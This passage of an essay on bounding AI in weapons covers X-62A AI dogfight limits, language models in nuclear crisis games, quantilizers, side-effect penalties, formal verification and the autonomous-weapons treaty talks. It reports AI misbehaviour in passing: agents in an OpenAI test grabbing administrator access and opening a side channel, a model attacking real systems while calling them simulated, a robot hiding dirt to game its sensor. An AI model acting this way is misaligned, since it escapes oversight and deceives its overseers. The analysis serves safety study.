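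The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, warn that extra rewards for intermediate steps speed up learning but often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. They instead trained their own best agents by having them practise against earlier versions of themselves and in scenarios that gradually became harder.

### The rules in a real aircraft

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, had people on board, so the AI agents flying it had to follow safety rules. The agents began flying it in late 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added them before these fights. An agent trained without them might have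 learned turns that would break a real wing.

*Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's account of its own part in the project, describes some of the other limits. The aircraft had to break off if they went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of each other. On early flights, test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun attack. They suggested a rule of thumb linking its closing speed to its distance, which the engineers added to its training. Shield AI says the next flights were more precise and safer. The company has a product to sell, but its account is believable partly because it admits a fault.

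The new rule was a trained limit, and the X-62A also had enforced limits. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

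This record is good but short. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights, and the pilots did not have to take over on any of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a system that needs a human to step in on as many as 13% of its flights. The calculation also assumes that every flight tested the same system, but Kohler writes that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

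In September 2024 another team tried out a program on the X-62A that enforces an additional limit by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the program passed all 14 of its tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. But a human was flying, and an AI that had trained for millions of rounds against the same program might find weaknesses that a test pilot would not think to look for.

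Learning agents have surprised their crews in flight. In 2025, students at the school and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested agents that had learned to dodge simulated missiles. When one agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose outwards, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled back on the stick. The manoeuvre left the crew floating out of their seats. Aerospace America quotes a fighter pilot on the project as saying that the agents sometimes did things pilots would not recognise as a standard way to evade a missile.

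The agent learned that turn, and its method went beyond its designers' own. Nobody on the project describes the turn as breaking a limit. The crew took back the controls whenever an agent went outside its safety parameters, but the article doesn't say how often this happened. That figure would measure how well the limits learned in training held when the agents moved from simulation to flight.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

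The limits on a political leader in a crisis are less precise than pilots' training rules, and some are unwritten. Researchers have studied how language models treat such limits by having them play national leaders. Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now several generations old. Rivera and others found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and others found models more aggressive than human experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

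In a much longer test, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or a misunderstanding. This happened at least once in 86% of the games.

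In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Threats and alerts did not count as use. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and only Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the program's random accidents escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

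The models did not exceed any limit Payne had set, because he gave them nuclear use as an option and no rule against it. The games test whether training alone had made the models reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. But in games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches against the other models.

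Payne suspects that OpenAI's training had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that an approaching defeat could overcome this restraint. This would fit other evidence that trained limits weaken in unfamiliar situations. Payne acknowledges that this is a guess, because outsiders cannot see how OpenAI trained the model. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the change.

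A sceptic can object that the models were role-playing. The instructions cast them as leaders of rival superpowers, one of them a risk-taker. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Each game had a winner and no real casualties. A novelist could write the same scenes without wanting to start a nuclear war. People did not play the same games, so there is no human score to compare with the 95%. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

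The objection is right that the headline figure of 95% does not estimate the chance that a model in a real command system would recommend a nuclear strike. Such a system would have different instructions and information, and its users would presumably not ask it to play a reckless president.

But the objection assumes that a model would behave differently in a real crisis, which would only help if the model could distinguish a real crisis from a simulated one. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while writing that they were simulated. A staff officer's AI adviser would probably see the same kind of text in an exercise as in a war. Payne's games are best taken as a reason to test any such adviser under many conditions, including deadlines, before anyone relies on its restraint.

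### The school at Minab

In February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. This is the hardest of these cases to judge because it is disputed whether AI had any part in choosing the target. One view is that outdated intelligence caused the strike.

If that view is right, the Minab strike resulted from outdated data. If a target list still described the school as part of the military complex next door, a careful officer who trusted the list would have approved the same strike as a computer, and neither would have gone beyond their instructions. Both explanations could also be true. An AI system might have passed on an old entry from the list, or produced targets so quickly that nobody had time to check how old the entries were. AI would then have contributed to the deaths without exceeding its limits.

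To support the strong claim, an investigator would need records showing that a system selected the school despite a rule that should have excluded it. Vals AI's later experiment with satellite images of the school cannot replace those records, because it does not show which systems the US military used in February or what they recommended.

### Secrecy and the missing cases

None of these cases documents a learning weapon that exceeded its designers' limits in combat. The Patriot systems did not learn. Falco and the agents on the X-62A learned, but they fought in simulations and trials, and the language models played a game. AI's role at Minab is disputed.

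This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have heard of such a case. Much of the relevant information is secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot report and kept the rest classified, and officials would not say who won the X-62A's mock dogfights. The Patriot failures are unusually well documented, probably because they killed American and British personnel, whose governments had to explain the deaths. If a weapon attacked the wrong vehicle deep in enemy territory, there might be no witness who knew its instructions.

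A small calculation gives a sense of how little the silence proves. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that at least one such incident has happened and that none has. Suppose also that an incident would have a 30% chance of becoming public. Having heard of none, that person should lower the probability from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

If an incident had a 90% chance of becoming public, the probability would fall to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the answer depends on the openness of armed forces. Secrecy should not raise the estimate, because it is not evidence of a runaway weapon.

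Investigators with full access can also struggle to establish why a weapon failed. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the 2003 shootdowns happened. In 1991 Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use the recorders, and the warning about the clock came from Israel. To investigate an attack by a learning weapon, investigators would need the trained model as well as a recording, so that they could test whether the model makes the same choice again.

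## Ways to bound a machine, and what each one guarantees

Engineers, commanders and governments can limit a weapon before it fails. *Bounded design* means building a machine so that its task, methods, effects or authority stay within stated limits. The term applies both to weapons and to AI that designs them. Each kind of limit guarantees something only if a particular assumption holds. An assumption about how far a drone can fly on one battery is easier to check than one about how carefully a tired officer reads a screen.

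### Machines that advise instead of acting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. Both kinds of machine work out which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and some good alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

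A tool affects the world only through the people who use its output, so they always have a chance to reject a bad plan. The design system behind Aires Tide was close to a tool, since it ran simulations by itself but its options went to engineers.

The chance to review a plan helps little if the user can't recognise a bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a summary must leave out most of a plan's consequences, so the program has to choose which ones its user would care about. A summary of a test vehicle's payload temperatures would not mention that the design seals the sensors inside. A user can also connect a tool to equipment that carries out whatever it recommends, which turns the tool into an agent. The limit applies only to what the machine itself does, so the list of toxic molecules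 from MegaSyn, a pure tool, would still help a poisoner.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different limit on tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Under his plan, which he called comprehensive AI services, developers would build many specialised systems instead of one general agent. Each service would have a bounded task and limited resources and time to finish it. A translation service, for example, would take a text, return a translation and stop. Drexler argued that such services could together do everything people want from a general intelligence, including improving AI, without any single system pursuing long-term goals.

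If the services are separate, a fault in one can damage only what that service can reach. The stent project had some of this protection, because the language model wrote files describing shapes while conventional software checked and simulated them. But separation is hard to maintain. OpenAI intended the agents in its July security test to work separately, but they set up a message board. Some tasks also sound bounded but aren't. A service whose task is "defend this port" would make most of the decisions that worry people about autonomous weapons.

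*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and is designed only to predict and explain it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty as probabilities, so the system doesn't commit to one theory while others still fit the data.

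The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent takes an action a, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and allows the action only if

P(harm | a) ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold that people choose. If the estimates are correct and ε is 1 in 10,000, a million permitted actions could still include about 100 harmful ones, so a busy agent needs a very low threshold.

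The guardrail needs a definition of harm as well as good estimates, which is awkward for a weapon because it is meant to do harm. A guardrail for a missile battery would have to let it destroy a bomber but not an airliner, so its designers could leave a specification gap in the definition, just as they could in the weapon's objective. As of 2025, the proposal was a research plan, not a working system. Even if researchers build the system, somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a military goal and carry out each answer.

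### Limits on how hard a machine searches

Strong search makes a faulty score more dangerous, so another approach is to have the machine accept an option that scores below the best. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

Suppose the air force accepts any interceptor that stops at least 90% of hostile targets. Interceptor A stops 900 out of 1,000, and interceptor B stops 950 but wrongly engages 50 times as many civilian tracks. Both pass, and so does a system that fires at everything on the radar. A satisficing search accepts whichever of the three it examines first, so it does no harm only if it starts with A. Satisficing guarantees only that the chosen design meets the threshold. If the machine is unsure whether a design will reach 90%, it may also keep adding firepower to become more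 certain, which amounts to maximising again.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a stronger guarantee. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted set of actions and a probability for each, such as how often a competent engineer would choose it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it acts as the engineer would in the highest-scoring 1% of cases.

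The guarantee takes only two steps to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards most of the set and scales up what remains, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

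Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of a random choice from the trusted set. So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the random choice.

If 1 in 10,000 trusted actions leads to disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes disaster at most 1 time in 100. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the top 1% by score. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. An air force that used the quantilizer 100 times would face, at worst, about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If it set q to 0.0001 to get better designs, the bound would rise to 1, which guarantees nothing.

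This result is attractive mainly because nobody has to write down c. The same bound holds for airliners, ferries and any kind of harm the designers forgot, as long as the trusted set rarely causes it. Taylor also proved that no other selection method gets a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same bound for every possible kind of harm.

However, the designs will not be as good. In the earlier example of a score made up of equal parts true quality and error, the best-scoring of a million designs was about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. Designs that a quantilizer samples from the top 1% would average about 1.9 standard deviations better.

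A more serious problem is that a new weapon has no history to supply a trusted set. An air force might have such a set for an existing weapon. If crews have used an interceptor at many different settings over the years and almost none of them led to disaster, a quantilizer could choose among the better settings. For new designs, engineers would need a record of about 30,000 designs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 1 in 10,000, and no country has built close to that many kinds of interceptor.

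Engineers could generate designs at random, but nobody would know how often those designs cause disasters in use. They could also train a model to imitate good engineers and treat its suggestions as the trusted set. A rare mistake in the imitation could then become up to 100 times more common at q = 0.01.

The trusted set also limits what the search can find. If engineers would come up with a truly new design one time in a billion, the quantilizer will choose it at most one time in 10 million. The guarantee is therefore most useful for designs that resemble old ones, where engineers need an AI least.

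### Penalties and hard limits on effects

Designers can also try to limit what a machine changes in the world while it works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. Nobody can list every object the robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for side effects.

Alexander Turner and colleagues describe one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent n side goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. For an action a in situation s, the adjusted reward is

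R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at side goal i from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses points for smashing a vase because it can no longer do anything that needs an intact vase. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so the agent also loses points for acquiring new abilities, for example by disabling its off switch.

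This kind of penalty fits a design agent better than a weapon. A design agent should leave the rest of the laboratory's computers unchanged. OpenAI's agents took administrator access, and a penalty on new abilities would discourage a design agent from doing the same. But a missile is supposed to make a large, irreversible change. A penalty small enough to let it destroy a warship may also let it sink a ferry. The method also treats doing nothing as harmless, which is untrue for an air defence battery under attack.

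A penalty of any kind is a price, and a machine will pay the price if the gain is larger. A *hard constraint* instead rules out the forbidden behaviour, whatever the machine would gain from it. The cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug provides a clear comparison. Osei counted one unit of cost for each piece of dirt that the robot hid, and one more if it was still carrying a piece at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, so in every run

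improvement in sensor reading = dirt delivered + cost

The figures for Osei's two trained robots fit exactly: 2 = 0 + 2 without the penalty and 3 = 2 + 1 with it.

If a program outside the robot holds the cost to at most K, by ending the run or blocking certain actions, the equation gives

dirt delivered ≥ improvement in sensor reading − K

Suppose the designers remove the robot's ability to hide dirt. The robot can carry only one piece at a time, so the cost can never exceed 1, and the sensor can overstate the deliveries by at most one piece. These limits hold in every run, not just on average.

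Osei proved the general result but trained the robot only with the penalty, so nobody has shown how well a robot would learn under the hard limit. A robot that isn't allowed to cheat may also satisfy the inequality by doing very little. The result also holds only if the list of ways to cheat is complete. If the list left out covering the sensor, for example, the robot could improve the reading that way with no deliveries and no recorded cost, and the equation would be false.

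If designers apply a constraint only during training, the machine has a trained limit, which may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. To preserve the guarantee, they have to keep the blocking program running after the machine is deployed.

### A drone that chose its target

Armed forces have long limited weapons by place, time and type of target. In January 2026, a small ALMA drone from BAE Systems, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, flew over a test range in Sweden. It detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people defined the mission and launched the drone, and that a reserve pilot never had to step in. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the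 drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

The drone's makers wanted it to choose a target, and as far as anyone has reported, it chose one within the parameters they had set. But the public evidence is thin. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter trial at the same site with no operator involved in the pursuit, but it names a different aircraft and different target vehicles, so it may concern another flight. A single success is also very weak evidence of reliability, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

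A limit on where a machine can attack is valuable because it doesn't depend on how well the machine recognises targets. If a drone cannot release a weapon outside a marked area, even a terrible classifier cannot make it hit anything elsewhere. Some such limits hardly depend on software. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour with a 20-minute battery can't get more than 20 kilometres from its launch point in still air.

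A software boundary works only if the drone can determine its location, and an enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals it uses to do so. The boundary also doesn't protect people inside the permitted area. A map that still showed the school at Minab as part of the military complex would have put the children inside that area.

People can enter an area after someone has drawn the boundary, so time matters as well as place. Suppose civilian vehicles cross a stretch of road at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 3% during a 20-minute flight, and about 63% if the drone waits overhead for ten hours.

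Governments have set time limits on weapons since at least 1907, when a Hague treaty required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret the laws of war, counts mines as simple autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and no person chooses the moment. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces now use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene.

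The usual targets of autonomous weapons are incoming missiles, radars and warships, which are military whatever happens around them. A house is a lawful target only while soldiers use it, and a weapon switched on an hour earlier may not detect that they have left. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, comes close to such a limit because it searches for radars. Its users still need to be sure that it can tell an air defence radar from one at a civilian airport.

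### Proofs about software

A mathematical proof can cover every case, even when there are too many to test. In *formal verification*, someone states a property of a program in precise logic and then proves that the program always has it. A fairly small program called a proof checker goes through every step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to trust its author, so the method suits AI models that are capable but not fully reliable.

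Until recently, formal verification was too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of this work. For example, a model might prove that programs built from a library, a collection of reusable code, cannot crash with a memory error as long as they run a single thread and their input is below a set size.

The proof applies only under the conditions in that statement. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or faults other than memory errors. It also doesn't show that the library does what its users want.

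A correct proof can therefore still leave a gap in the specification. For example, a programmer in the 1980s could have proved that a Patriot battery's clock error shifts the range gate by no more than 55 metres for a missile at Scud speed, provided the battery has run for no more than eight hours. That theorem was still true on the day of the attack at Dhahran, but it did not apply because the battery there had been running for more than 100 hours.

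The proof might also have helped because the programmer would have had to write down the eight-hour condition to prove anything useful. Army officials could then have warned crews about eight hours instead of "very long run times".

Narrow proofs can be valuable in weapons. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) describes a DARPA project that rebuilt the software of an uncrewed military helicopter using formal methods. Hackers given access to one part of its computer system failed to take over the rest. A similar proof could show that a drone's release mechanism never opens while its reported position is outside the permitted area. Engineers would still have to make sure the reported position is correct.

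Learned parts are harder to verify, partly because nobody can define an ambulance in terms of pixels. Researchers have had some success verifying small networks whose inputs are ordinary quantities. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs included the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what the network should advise when that aircraft was far away and slow.

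*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the method to AI systems that act in the world. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the world and a definition of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier would prove that the AI's actions lead only to those outcomes. The proof would apply only to the model, so if the model left something out, as the calculations behind Castle Bravo did, a verified system could still cause a disaster.

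### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense bounds autonomous weapons mainly by deciding who may approve them. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often say it does.

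Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The weapons must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish their attacks within the time and area that their commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attack, which seem to include Patriot.

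This process ensures that identifiable people have looked at the evidence and accepted responsibility for the weapon. It works only if the evidence matches the way the armed forces will use the weapon. A written rule doesn't stop a weapon from firing, and the Army came to depend on the automatic mode that it had once told Patriot units not to use. This happened because the users changed what they did, not because the original decision was faulty.

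The directive is also one department's policy, which a later secretary can rewrite, and it binds no other country. It covers weapons that select and engage targets, not the software that engineers use to design them. An AI like the one behind Aires Tide could propose a weapon with no autonomy, and the directive would not apply to the AI or the weapon.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a different check. Countries that have joined the addition must review every new weapon and decide whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined it but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

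The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They have to be able to predict what it will do, and the ICRC argues that this may be impossible for a machine that nobody can explain. If the way the weapon chooses targets later changes, perhaps because it has kept learning, its owner has to review it again.

Repeated legal reviews may be hard to reconcile with the way companies now update software. Scaleout advertises a system in which ground stations retrain a drone's recognition model on what their own units have seen, combine the results and send the new model to whole swarms "without manual intervention". This could fix errors quickly, but it could also replace the model within days of the lawyers' review. An army could require a fixed set of tests before each update, but somebody would have to decide how large a change also needs a new legal review.

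Another weakness of reviews is that each government judges its own weapons. Governments disagree about what existing law requires, so one may approve a weapon that another would reject.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, their area and time of operation, and their use near civilians, and by requiring human supervision.

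The first ban is more relevant to machines that exceed their designers' limits. It would prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, even if they have not yet done anything wrong. The ICRC already considers many such weapons illegal, because the laws of war forbid weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. It compares using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain to "blind firing". It is especially worried about machines that keep learning after activation, and about swarms, whose combined behaviour may be predictable only as a set of probabilities.

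Probability alone can't make a weapon unacceptable, because gunners also can predict only the probability of where an artillery shell will land. The better argument is that users may know much less about a classifier's errors. Gunners have measured the scatter of their shells, and it centres on the point they aimed at. A classifier's mistakes may all fall on vehicles of a certain colour, and its users may not find out until the weapon attacks one. A workable treaty would need to define how much testing makes a weapon "sufficiently" predictable, which the ICRC's wording leaves open.

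The United Nations and the ICRC repeated their call for both bans in August 2026. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the first would cover weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, whether the cause lies in the design or arises during use.

Their hopes rested on a conference in Geneva that November, where members reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

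The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference agreed on a weaker plan. A group of government experts will draft an international agreement in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

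The Swiss chair called the result of the UN talks a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it "glass half full or half empty".

A drafting mandate is some progress, since the experts will have a text to debate. But as of late 2026 the convention has no binding rule specific to autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war still apply to them. Even a good treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the countries most advanced in these weapons are the least eager for one. The ICRC points out that some earlier bans worked best because governments agreed on them before anyone had used the weapon. Its main modern example is blinding lasers, banned in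 1995. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so a full ban would be harder to achieve.

### Whether a person can still judge

Soldiers make a practical case for keeping a human in charge. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. They were 20 hours into a battle, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers.

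Ramos writes that an AI might have prevented the mistake in this story by pointing out contradictions in the reports, so he wants machines to inform the decision. But he opposes letting them make it, because he thinks that deciding to kill in close combat takes judgement about intentions, which a machine that compares images with learned patterns does not have. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

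The argument is persuasive that the task is difficult, but less persuasive about whether humans or machines do it better. Ramos had experienced troops, air support and several sources of information, and still got it wrong. To know whether a machine would do worse, someone would have to compare the two on similar decisions. Regardless of which is more accurate, a human can be held responsible in a way that a classifier can't. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

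A place can be simple for sensors and still contain things that a weapon must not hit. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in well-ordered airspace, and the ICRC tolerates them in places without civilians. Yet Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the sky over Iraq and Kuwait, where there were no children or rubble to confuse it.

The main objection to relying on human judgement, raised by Wiener, is that people may have no time to use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a crew facing several missiles at once has less for each. The ICRC's partial answer is that the law may require a slower weapon if the attacker could reasonably have used one that allowed a human to intervene and spare civilians. That answer suits a planned attack on a building but is of little use to a ship with a missile 20 seconds away.

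Commanders may not allow enough time for a decision even when it is available. In a 2024 investigation of Israel's Lavender system for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military disputed the account of how it uses such systems. If the report is right, the officers had little opportunity to use their formal authority over each decision.

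Opacity causes a different problem, which more time doesn't solve. Suppose a machine wrongly selects 1 target in 10, and a human reviewer misses 1 bad selection in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 target in 100 is wrong after the review. If the reviewer sees only the machine's display and makes the same mistakes, the figure stays at 1 in 10. Patriot's display in 2003 showed a missile heading for the battery, and the crew had no other picture to compare it with.

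Review is most useful when the reviewer has another source of information, such as a fresh photograph or a call to the unit on the ground. An engineer who receives a design from an AI can usually get that information by building the part and testing it. A missile crew often has neither a second source nor the time to consult one, so it has to rely on limits set before the battle.

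## Arguments for and against open-ended design

A missile crew with seconds to act needs a weapon that does what they expect. The engineers designing the next missile may want software that surprises them, because a program that proposes only what they expect saves time but gives them no new ideas. Some AI researchers think the most capable machines will have to be *open-ended*, meaning they keep producing new results instead of working towards a fixed goal.

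### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. Suppose an observer studies a system's aircraft designs and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended to that observer if it keeps producing new designs, and if studying the earlier designs makes the later ones easier to predict.

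Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product T after studying the first t products. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

For example, an engineer who has studied 10 designs might predict the 11th with an error of 2 and the 50th with an error of 5, because the later design is more novel. After studying 40 designs, the engineer might predict the 50th with an error of only 3, having learned from the additional 30.

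Random static on a television is not open-ended, because a viewer who has learned that every pattern is equally likely has nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise is not open-ended either, because the old channels do not help a viewer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse could never learn the principles behind a series of aircraft designs, and an alien who knew everything about flight would find nothing new in them.

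Open-endedness is different from generality. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is open-ended by this definition but can only play Go. In training, it kept finding ways to win that surprised experts, who then improved by studying them. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text can discuss almost anything, but it isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would eventually stop being surprised by what the model wrote.

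Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions, so it is also distinct from open-endedness. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires by itself but never does anything new, and an open-ended search can have a person choose which results to develop further. Self-improvement does not make a system open-ended either. A drone that retrains its image classifier every night may get better at recognising vehicles without ever learning to do anything else.

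AlphaGo is evidence that an open-ended machine can have a fixed goal. Its goal was always to win at Go, but it kept finding new ways to play because it played against versions of itself, which improved as it did, much as Alpha and Beta improved together in Samuel's checkers program.

Novelty can also run out. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible variants. After about a month of training, it was producing little that was new. They attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

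### Keeping an archive

An ordinary optimiser keeps its best design and drops the rest. This can be a mistake, because a poor design may contain an idea that a much better one will need. Researchers call such designs *stepping stones*. The MAP-Elites algorithm preserves them by comparing each design only with others that behave like it.

Suppose engineers want gliders that fly far. They draw a grid with ten ranges of weight along one side and ten ranges of wingspan along the other, then run these steps:

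1. Put a few starting designs into the squares where they belong.
2. Pick one of the stored designs at random.
3. Alter it.
4. Test the new design to find how far it flies and which square it belongs in.
5. Store it if the square is empty or if it flies further than the design already there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

The program keeps a heavy glider that flies badly as long as it beats other heavy gliders of the same wingspan. Later, the program may alter it into a lighter glider that flies further than anything else in the archive. A search that kept only the best glider would have discarded the heavy one that led to it.

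The archive preserves variety only in the features engineers chose for the grid. If two gliders have the same weight and wingspan but one is much easier to repair, the program keeps whichever flies further. Engineers who use an archive can therefore still leave out something important, just as they can when writing a specification.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used this algorithm to evolve programs that fight each other in Core War, a game from 1984. The programs share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns running one instruction at a time. The goal is to keep running while making the others crash. The researchers work at MIT and the company Sakana AI, and the US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work.

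GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote and altered the programs. The archive sorted them by how many parallel processes they started and how much of the memory they used. In a battle between N programs, N points are spread evenly over the running time, and the programs still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two programs crashes its opponent exactly halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

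The team first tried a fixed target. For each of 294 programs written by people, they ran a 1,000-step search for a program that would beat it. As a set, the evolved programs beat or tied with 283 of the 294 (96.3%). Each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because it had evolved to beat one opponent. The evolved programs still did much better than those the language model wrote without any search, which beat an average of 1.7%.

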